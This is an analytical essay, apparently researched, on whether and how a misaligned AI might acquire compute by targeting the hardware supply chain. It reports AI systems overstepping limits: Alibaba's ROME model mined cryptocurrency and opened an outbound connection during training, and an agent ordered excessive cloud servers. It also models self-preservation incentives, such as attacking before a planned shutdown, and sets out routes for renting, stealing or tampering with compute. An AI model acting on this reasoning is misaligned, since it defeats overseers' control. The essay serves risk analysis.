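# Would a capable misaligned AI target the hardware supply chain?

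## How AI hardware is made and rented, and what it means to target it

The AI hardware supply chain consists of the companies that design, make, assemble and rent out the chips AI runs on. Most of the difficult work happens in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and at several stages only one to three companies can meet the current standard. The finished chips go into data centres, whose owners use them or rent them out. Every AI system needs such chips to run, including any that has escaped its developers' control. Would such a system, if capable enough, target the supply chain, and at which stage?

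A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such goals can appear without anyone writing them in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers do not code a model's behaviour by hand. An automated training process sets the model's weights, which are hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, and no one can adjust them afterwards to give the model a particular goal. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Copies are also easy to move. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the largest openly published models at around 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable disk.

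Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. It is usually counted in accelerators, which are chips built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Accelerators differ a great deal in speed, so the research group Epoch AI converts them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit is based on the chips' specifications, and their performance in practice can differ.

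An AI is "sufficiently capable" if it can carry out a given attack from start to finish without human help, so the threshold depends on the attack. Renting a server under a false name takes some skill with web forms and payments, while changing a chip's circuit without its designers noticing takes far more skill.

The amount of compute involved varies just as widely. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A rough calculation shows how small a foothold (enough compute to run at least one copy of a model) can be. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1-terabyte model needs thirteen of them to fit, and two standard eight-chip servers would hold it with a little room to spare. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Epoch AI's analysis *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates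 that chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the two servers would hold less than a millionth of the total.

### From design file to data centre

An accelerator begins as a file in which engineers at a chip designer lay out tens of billions of transistors or more. Nobody could do this without specialised software. Synopsys and Cadence, both in the United States, and the German group Siemens supply nearly all of the software used for advanced chips. Slightly more companies design the chips themselves. Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), and AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei compete for the rest.

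Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon have no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to order. The foundry uses light to print each design, layer by layer, onto wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print with it.

The main foundry is Taiwan's TSMC, which had a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second in the same ranking with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares probably understate TSMC's position in AI, because they also count cheaper chips for televisions and laptops. Barnett writes that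 a small number of factories produce virtually the whole supply of high-end AI chips. TSMC also has no advanced capacity to spare. 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026) reports that orders for AI servers kept its 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines fully loaded.

To become an accelerator, a finished piece of logic silicon (a die) needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. According to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chip plans, the logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with very dense wiring, and thousands of short connections run between them. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies and eight memory stacks this way. TSMC does much of this packaging as well as printing the dies, so a designer that found another source of wafers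 could still depend on TSMC.

Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to rounded figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). The ranking can change quickly. Samsung's share had been 21% a quarter earlier, and *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in HBM sales against $7.6 billion. That estimate is based on regional export statistics, so it may be off.

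Companies such as ASML, TSMC and the HBM makers are chokepoint firms, meaning that the supply chain depends on their products and cannot quickly replace them. Server assembly is less concentrated. Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro and others mount the packaged accelerators on boards, add ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and ship complete servers or whole racks. One of Nvidia's current rack models holds 72 GPUs.

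Most racks end up with a few owners. The hyperscalers, which are the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Smaller firms whose main business is renting out accelerators, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. They account for a larger share of new sales than of the existing stock. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that in Nvidia's latest quarter, $60.1 billion of data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion, or 44%, came from neoclouds and AI labs. The hyperscalers' share of AI compute can be higher than their share of Nvidia's sales because they also use chips of their own design, which don't appear in Nvidia's accounts.

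According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. It is therefore normal for an AI model to run on someone else's hardware, and that alone gives a cloud company no reason for alarm.

### Years, months and minutes

The stages of the chain move at very different speeds, and factories are the slowest. A new plant for advanced chips takes several years to plan, build and equip, and more money does little to speed this up. The memory market in 2026 is a good example. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports Counterpoint's figures for DRAM, the general type of memory that includes HBM. Third-quarter revenue was nearly five times what it had been a year earlier, while shipments rose by only about 4%. Counterpoint does not expect the main new factories to start production until 2028. A new way of making chips takes even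 longer. Barnett writes that such processes have historically needed decades to mature.

In an existing factory, an advanced wafer goes through hundreds of steps and typically takes around three months to make. Packaging, testing and server assembly add to that. The customer then has to install the machines, and analysts can only estimate how long that takes. Epoch AI considers a lag of one or two quarters between delivery and use. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running by then if the lag is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. The wait is longer if the buyer has no data centre ready, and getting power to a site often causes delays. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that high-voltage lines need permits, land and lengthy construction, and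 can take longer to arrange than the power plants that feed them.

Renting a few servers takes minutes. A customer with an approved account and a valid payment method picks a machine from a menu, and the cloud company's software starts it without anyone reviewing the order. But a customer who wants thousands of accelerators in one place has to negotiate a contract, often well before the machines exist, and deal with salespeople, lawyers and credit checks.

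An AI that needs compute this week can get it only from machines that are already running. An attack on a factory would change how much compute exists next year or the year after, and wouldn't help the attacker before then.

### China's separate chain

China is building a second supply chain because US export controls block its access to the best accelerators and lithography machines. Huawei designs the leading Chinese accelerators, the Ascend series, and SMIC makes a growing share of them. CXMT is the country's largest memory manufacturer.

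*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, uses satellite pictures to estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted and sized the cooling units outside the buildings, worked out how much heat those units could remove, and concluded that four of the buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of the four were already running. From their estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time, and assuming four months between sale and use, they estimated that the campus held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents.

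This makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7% of the compute of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The method builds one estimate on another, and Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have roughly an eighth of Colossus 2's compute.

China's main shortage is of chips, not buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for the speed of each chip, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

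HBM limits Huawei's output most. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC's manufacturing technology also limits Huawei's output. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest GPUs. Without better lithography machines, SMIC is unlikely to catch up this decade.

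The chain also depends on foreign parts. Analysts who took apart a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI's model projects that the stockpile will run out in 2026. Most of the output stays in China for now. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds what it can make. An AI looking for accelerators outside China would therefore find mostly chips that came through TSMC.

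### Four aims

People who talk about an AI "targeting the supply chain" can have four quite different aims in mind.

The most direct way to target AI hardware is to use compute that already exists. The AI needs only access to running machines. It could rent them ("Renting compute with false accounts, stolen credentials and stolen money"), break into them ("Taking over machines that are already running"), or get help from an insider ("Influence over people inside cloud, chip and equipment firms"). It can gain compute this way within minutes or days.

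An AI could also try to obtain new chips, for example by diverting a shipment or changing who receives an order. The chips would need a building, power and a network connection before the AI could use them, so this aim requires human helpers or a front company and takes months at best. "Attacks on chokepoint firms and the diversion of chips" covers this aim.

Tampering changes what the hardware does while leaving it with its owners. The change could be in the circuit itself, in the firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages a chip) or in an update from the vendor. The AI would gain hidden access to many machines, or a way around devices that report how people use them. Barnett lists subverting such monitoring among the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. A corrupted update can reach machines already in use, while a corrupted design must first go through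 months of manufacturing. "Tampering with chips, firmware and updates" covers both.

Finally, an AI could try to deny hardware to rival developers, governments, or other AI systems. It could do this by damaging a factory or its suppliers, and the effect could last because factories take years to replace. The AI would get no compute from the damage, and would shrink the future supply that it may itself depend on. "Attacks on chokepoint firms and the diversion of chips" also covers this aim, and "Where concentration helps the defence and where it hurts" discusses whether having so few firms makes such attacks easier to stop.

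The same break-in can serve more than one of these aims. An intruder in a foundry's network might want to redirect an order, alter a design or halt production, and the foundry could not tell which from the traces of the entry alone.

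## Why an AI would want more compute, and when it would leave the supply chain alone

An AI would target servers or chips only if they were useful to it. The usual argument that they would be is instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro put forward in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. Agents with very different final goals, which they value for their own sake, may share many instrumental goals, which they pursue as a means to something else. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives survival as perhaps the most obvious example, since an agent has to survive whether its final goal is to fetch coffee or make paperclips. Other candidates include keeping one's final goals unchanged, gathering information, improving one's own reasoning and acquiring resources.

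In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals. It "wants" compute if it tends to choose actions that get it compute, whether or not it has any feelings.

Compute is useful for almost anything an AI might do, and Tarsney lists it with money and energy as an all-purpose resource. An AI with more compute can run more copies of itself, work longer on a problem or train a better successor. It also becomes harder to shut down if some copies run where its developers cannot reach them. Even a simple goal can use up any amount of hardware. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI that only calculates the digits of π, which never end.

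### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wanted something firmer than thought experiments, so they used a mathematical model called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each state a number. The agent collects the reward of every state it visits, but future rewards are discounted, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible. They asked what optimal policies tend to have in common when nobody knows the reward function.

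Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and cares only about where it ends up. Behind the first door, it can choose any one of three outcomes, A, B or C, and stay there. Behind the second door there is only D, which might represent being shut down. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome has a one-in-four chance of being the best, so the best outcome is behind the first door three times in four. The agent therefore usually takes the first door, even if it doesn't value open options for their own sake.

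Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward that an optimal agent could go on to collect from it, taken over all the reward functions the agent might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward of s itself, because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. E is the average over reward functions, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the dead end D has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state behind the first door has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

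The result also holds when the rewards are not evenly spread. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be shuffled across the four outcomes in 24 ways. The largest reward is behind the first door, which leads to three of the outcomes, in 18 of them. The general theorem covers any two actions that lead into separate parts of the environment, where the options behind one action include a relabelled copy of the options behind the other. The action with more options is then optimal in at least as many of the shuffles as the other action. Programmers often represent shutdown as a single state that leads nowhere else, so under most reward functions an optimal agent avoids it.

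This theorem is about being switched off and doesn't cover acquiring servers. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care a great deal about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that they offer no extended argument for this conjecture.

### Useful to have, costly to get

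In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom's definition combines. It can be true that resources would help an agent if it had them, but false that the agent should try to get them. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow doesn't plan to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and might well fail. Likewise, if an AI's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would delay the delivery.

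Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but lets them cover more than Turner and colleagues do. The agent can care about how an outcome comes about, including which action it took. An AI that calculates π might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to gather hardware. On these assumptions, in a single decision between two actions, random desires favour each action equally often. When one choice leads to others, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later. Gallow also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. There is no general bias towards acquiring resources, although in a particular decision the action that brings more resources may also leave more choices.

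Thorstad objects that an agent's other values can stop it from seizing a resource it would find useful. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if certain to get away with it, out of concern for other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An AI could have similar scruples even if it had a strong use for compute.

Thorstad also doubts that counting reward functions predicts much about real systems. Swapping two values on paper can turn a preference for helping an old woman across the street into a preference for robbing her, but someone who prefers to help her was not close to preferring the opposite. Training does not assign values by shuffling them. Thorstad then replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the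 theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Shutdown avoidance would then be surprisingly easy to fix, because developers could build a Dreamland. If a capable agent would instead treat the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

Tarsney answers Gallow and an earlier version of this critique, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), by defending a smaller claim. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one position includes every lottery that another does and extends the set in every direction, any agent that maximises expected utility and is not indifferent between all outcomes will prefer the larger set. It will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Extra compute comes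 close to such an improvement if it raises the chance of success at nearly anything, though Tarsney concedes that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few good ones, so the two may choose differently. Prediction is easier if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would suit almost any goal. It is much harder in a world with many strong parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent might want.

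The cloud and chip industries are closer to that second world. An AI that breaks into a data centre faces security teams, other companies and governments, and winning would still leave it far from absolute power. But much of Thorstad's argument is against the claim that AI would permanently disempower humanity, and stealing the use of two servers takes a much weaker motive. A goal-directed AI would probably accept extra compute if there were no downside. Whether it would attack someone to get compute depends on its other values and its situation.

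### When an attack would pay

Even an AI with no scruples would need four more things to be true before an attack made sense:

- **It has too little compute now.** An AI that just wants to keep running may already have enough, while one that wants to train a successor needs far more.
- **Lawful or quiet growth is slower.** Developers and customers buy more compute for AI systems that do useful work. An AI in that position can get more by doing its job well.
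- **The payoff comes soon enough.** If the AI has to wait months for new chips, its developers may have replaced it by the time they arrive.
- **The risk of discovery is acceptable.** If the developers catch one copy, they can retrain or withdraw the model that all the copies share.

A simple inequality puts these conditions together. An attack is worth it if

p·B > (1 − p)·L + C

Here p is the chance of success, B is the benefit of succeeding, L is the loss if the AI is caught, and C is the value of the resources the attempt uses, whether or not it succeeds. B should include only what the attack adds to the best peaceful alternative, so if the AI would get the same servers next month anyway, B is one month's use of them. The inequality assumes the AI is caught whenever it fails, which slightly understates the expected value of attacking. Solving for p shows that an attack is worthwhile only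 if p is greater than (L + C) / (B + L).

The table compares two situations. In the first, an AI works inside a laboratory and expects to be given more compute. In the second, an AI has lost its authorised access and runs on a small amount of compute that it may lose. Both are assumed to have a 40% chance of success. The numbers are illustrative and have no source.

| | AI inside a laboratory | AI already cut off |
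|---|---|---|
| Benefit (B) | 20 | 80 |
| Loss if caught (L) | 100 | 5 |
| Cost (C) | 2 | 2 |
| p·B, with p = 40% | 8 | 32 |
| (1 − p)·L + C, with p = 40% | 62 | 5 |
| Attack pays if p is above | 85% | about 8% |

The laboratory AI should wait, because it has a lot to lose and will get most of what it could steal anyway. An intrusion would be worth attempting only if the AI were at least 85% sure of success, a level of confidence that is hard to reach while the people who run it are watching. Tarsney makes a similar exception for agents that already have very desirable prospects without seeking power. The AI that has been cut off has little to lose, so even a poor chance of success is worth taking.

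An AI's situation can shift from the first column towards the second even if the AI stays where it is. Suppose the laboratory announces that it will retire the model next month. If caught now, the AI would lose only a few weeks, so L might drop from 100 to 5. Even if B stays at 20, the threshold falls from 85% to 28%, and an attack with a 40% chance of success becomes worthwhile. The weeks before a planned shutdown or retraining may therefore be more dangerous than earlier months, if the AI knows about the plan and cares about the result.

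Delay has the opposite effect. Suppose the AI that has been cut off has a 10% chance each month of losing its foothold for good. Its chance of keeping that foothold for two years is about 8%, so a benefit of 80 that arrives then is worth only about 6 today. The threshold rises from about 8% to just over 60%. This gives a desperate AI a strong reason to prefer a cloud account to anything that involves a factory. The AI inside the laboratory is the one that can wait for a factory, but it also has the most to lose.

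These calculations assume an agent that weighs only consequences. Tarsney notes that an AI might have an aversion to seeking power that outweighs any gain, which would be a very large C in the inequality. The AI would also act on its own estimates of p and L, which can be wrong. An AI in the first column that believed its chance of success was 90% when it was 40% would attack, and would probably be caught. Some of the first attacks may therefore come from systems that have misjudged their chances, and those are the attacks defenders are most likely to see.

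### Taking resources to finish a task

An agent can also take compute without a long-term plan for it, because more machines seem useful for its current task. It may never consider what happens if someone notices. In that case, L doesn't affect its choice, and the threat of being shut down doesn't deter it.

The most widely discussed case of an AI taking compute without permission comes from Alibaba. A joint team there built ROME, an open-source model for programming and other multi-step tasks, and described it in the technical report *Let It Flow* (2025). The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), running commands and reading the results. The system then scores the attempt and adjusts the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

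Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first assumed an ordinary cause, such as a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the model itself had started the steps that led to the traffic.

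In one episode, the model opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address. Someone at that address could have used the connection to get into the server, bypassing the filters on incoming traffic. The team also found that the model had diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. The model had not been prompted to do either, and neither was needed for its tasks.

The Alibaba team called this behaviour "instrumental side effects" of letting a model use tools freely during reinforcement learning, and concluded that current models remain "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". The team then built training tasks with hidden hazards, such as a coding job that gives the model an incentive to change protected system files, and paired them with examples of safe behaviour.

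The team does not report how much GPU time the mining used, where any proceeds went, or any reasoning in which the model explains what the mining was for. Mining turns compute into money, so a model that wanted compute for its task would more likely have used the GPUs on the task. The team also does not report any attempt to buy more compute with the proceeds. The model may simply have produced a familiar sequence of commands with no further purpose, since language models have read a great deal about servers, including hijacked ones, and reinforcement learning makes them try many different things. The case shows that a model in training can take compute and open a way out without being told to, but it is weak evidence that the model did so as part of a plan.

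Some of the press coverage attributed a plan to the agent. SC Media's commentary column *The ROME Incident* asserts that the agent "had autonomously decided" that it needed more compute and capital to meet its performance goals, paid for services from corporate digital wallets, and gave its mining processes a misleading name. None of this is in the Alibaba team's account. The column also dates the alerts to March 2026, although the team's report dates from December 2025.

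In May 2026 another agent ran up a large bill without any hostile aim. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, describes the incident from the side of DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May the agent introduced itself on the project's site as "a friendly AI agent" and asked the administrators to register it. Its user wanted an index of the network by the following week because the agent's access key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, would expire then.

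InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the key gave the agent full access to the account. The agent decided that the scan needed five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, load balancers to spread the traffic, and backup capacity in case something failed. It then repeatedly ran its setup script and duplicated the whole arrangement. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later agreed to accept $1,894. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

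The agent had permission to rent machines, and it rented ordinary processors, not accelerators. It did not hide, and it announced itself to strangers. It simply overestimated what the task needed and had no limit on what it could order. The OpenAI agents in a July 2026 incident also had a narrow aim, which was to get test answers, not compute. "Taking over machines that are already running" covers that incident and the Frontier Risk Report by the evaluation group METR.

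An agent that is only trying to finish a task will use whatever compute is easiest to reach. ROME used the GPUs of its own training cluster, and the DN42 agent used an account it already had the key to. Neither had any reason to target a chip factory. Such agents are also easier to stop than one that plans around its defenders, provided that the limits apply before the machines start. AWS's billing data can lag by up to a day, so a spending alert would have reached the DN42 operator late. A rule against large servers on that account would have blocked the agent's first order.

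## Renting compute with false accounts, stolen credentials and stolen money

The DN42 agent could rent servers because its user had given it the key to an account. A misaligned AI without such a key would have to open an account under a false name or take over someone else's. Either way, the cloud company would check who the customer is, how they pay and what they run, and would limit how many machines they can have.

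### What a cloud company checks

Opening a small account often takes only an email address, a phone number and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups. Some sellers also want a photo of an identity document. The simplest checks are weak. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, describes a group that solved GitHub's puzzles with basic image analysis. At its peak in November 2022, the group opened three to five accounts a minute.

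A cloud company can test a payment card at sign-up, but it usually bills customers after they have used the machines, so a stolen card can pass the test and fail weeks later. Requiring payment in advance would stop customers who never meant to pay, but not an AI that pays with stolen money before the owner notices the theft.

The quota, which limits how many machines of each type an account can run, is harder to get around. New accounts usually get few accelerators or none, so a customer who wants dozens has to ask for them, and an employee may read the request. An AI could spread its order over many accounts, but the servers that hold one large model exchange data for every word it produces, so they would work slowly if they were scattered across several companies.

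Finally, the company can monitor what its machines do. Cryptocurrency mining, spam and attacks on other networks leave recognisable patterns, but a copy of an AI model answering requests looks like the ordinary business of thousands of customers. This makes monitoring weakest against an AI that only wants to run itself. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, write that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, and that some providers sell "confidential" computing in which they cannot see the customer's data. Heavy use might still look odd, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that even dangerous uses may not need enough compute to stand out.

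Stolen credentials get a thief past the first three checks. The company already knows the real customer, the card works, and the customer may have obtained a higher quota years ago. The thief's main remaining risk is that the customer notices the bill.

### What a foothold costs

Sixteen H100s can hold a 1-terabyte model, about the size of the largest open ones. The best proprietary models may be larger, but their developers rarely publish the sizes. Suppose that one takes up 5 terabytes. Eight servers with eight H100s each can just hold it:

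64 × 80 GB = 5,120 GB

If each accelerator costs $2.50 an hour, a year's rent is

64 × $2.50 × 8,760 hours = $1,401,600

The AI would need fewer chips if it rented newer ones. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eighteen could hold the same model, or twenty-four if the AI has to rent whole eight-chip servers. The table assumes that a B300 costs twice as much per hour as an H100. Both prices are assumptions, and actual rents depend on the seller, the contract length and how scarce the chips are.

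| Model size | Hardware | Assumed price per chip-hour | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 16 H100s | $2.50 | $960 | about $350,000 |
| 5 TB | 64 H100s | $2.50 | $3,840 | about $1.4 million |
| 5 TB | 24 B300s | $5.00 | $2,880 | about $1.05 million |

One copy of the weights can serve many agents at once because the accelerators can process several conversations in parallel. Each agent needs some memory of its own, however, and a 5-terabyte model leaves only 120 gigabytes free on eight servers with 64 H100s in total. If each agent needs 5 gigabytes, 24 agents fit, at $160 a day each. A ninth server would add 640 gigabytes, enough for 152 agents in all, and reduce the cost to about $28 a day each. An AI that can afford the minimum hardware therefore has a strong reason to get slightly more.

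Such a group of agents could write software, send messages, look for security flaws and try to earn money. They might struggle to earn enough to cover the rent, because customers could buy similar work from lawfully run copies of the same or better models. The AI couldn't train a successor of its own size. Barnett's lower figure for training a frontier model is 10,000 GPUs. If training took that many GPUs three months, it would take 64 of the same kind about 39 years.

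### What human thieves have obtained

People have stolen computing worth enough to pay for a misaligned AI's foothold, though not always on machines that could run the AI. Charles O. Parks III, of Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two well-known cloud companies between January and August 2021. He opened numerous accounts under different names and companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He also persuaded the companies to raise the accounts' limits, telling one of them that the machines were for an online training business that would serve 10,000 students at once. The business did not exist, and he used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

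The companies asked about the unusual usage and unpaid bills, but Parks deflected their questions. Parks also got them to defer billing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). Parks was arrested in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the period covered by the charges, pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, and was later sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

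The mining brought in nearly $1 million, or less than 29 cents for each dollar of computing. At that rate, an AI could not cover the cost of rented machines by mining on them. Parks also had to turn the coins into dollars through exchanges and bank accounts, which left a trail. An AI that used the compute directly would not need to convert coins into dollars.

PurpleUrchin took much less from each account, but Unit 42 found that the group had created more than 130,000 of them, about 100,000 on the application platform Heroku. The group relied mostly on free trials, but it also used accounts with false or possibly stolen cards and left the bills unpaid. One of the largest unpaid balances Unit 42 found was $190, though it suspected that others were much larger. Free accounts suit mining because each can mine alone on a small processor. A large AI model needs many accelerators working together,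 which thousands of small trial accounts do not provide. Unit 42 published its findings in January 2023 and did not report any arrests.

Thieves now also target API keys for AI services. An API key is a secret code that lets a program send requests to a model on the provider's servers, and the provider bills the key's owner for them. The security company Sysdig named the theft of such access "LLMjacking" in 2024 and estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small development company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month. In February 2026, someone used its key to run up about $82,000 in charges for Google's Gemini models in roughly two days.

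A larger theft took place in March 2026 at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. A flaw in the software, which the researcher had written with AI help, silently turned off the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an agent on the server for its key and set up a way to get back in (METR, 2026). Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of credits on publicly available models.

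METR didn't notice the theft sooner because its evaluations use large volumes of AI output, so its staff were used to heavy traffic and strange error messages. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill that might have alerted staff, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. The theft ended after staff realised that the extra usage did not come from any evaluation, traced it to the server, shut the server down and replaced the credentials.

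The next table converts each haul into the time it would pay for 64 H100s at $3,840 a day.

| Case | Value obtained | Duration | Equivalent rent for 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | over $3.5 million | 8 months | about 2.5 years |
| PurpleUrchin, one of the largest known balances | $190 | unknown | a little over an hour |
| Mexican developers | about $82,000 | 2 days | about 3 weeks |
| METR | about $600,000 | 3 weeks | about 5 months |

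The computing Parks obtained is the closest match to a foothold, because Parks could run any program on it. The stolen API keys only gave access to models on the providers' own servers, so an AI could not have loaded its weights there. A stolen key could still be useful to an AI whose developer sells access to it. A small program on a cheap server could send requests to the model and act on the answers, with most of the computation billed to the key's owner. The developer would still hold the weights and could stop the program by cancelling the key.

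These cases also show that a theft can last three weeks, which is long enough to matter to an AI that would otherwise lose its last server. But if every stolen account lasted three weeks, the AI would need about seventeen a year to keep running. If each theft carried a 5% chance of leading investigators to the whole operation, the operation would have about a 42% chance of lasting the year. An AI could improve those odds by keeping spare accounts, or by running copies that hold no information about one another.

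### How well AI models can do it

*RepliBench*, published in April 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, tests the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet: getting hold of its own weights, obtaining money or compute, installing itself on new machines, and staying on them. It has 20 groups of tasks. In one, the model signs up for an AWS account and passes email and text-message verification. In another, it has to set up a copy of itself that can make further copies. The Institute runs the tests in a sealed environment and, where it can, simulates outside services such as cloud companies and payment processors.

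One group of tasks tests whether a model can pass a know-your-customer check, in which a seller verifies a customer's identity before serving them. The model has to produce a fake identity card for an invented person and a matching selfie, and get both past a simple automated check. All seven models the Institute tested failed. Some tried to draw the card from basic shapes with a few lines of code. The Institute expected quick improvement, because better image generators came out soon after the tests.

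The models did better at the rest of the renting process. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose machines of a suitable size and make cryptocurrency payments. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. The best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only 9 when the Institute used the hardest versions.

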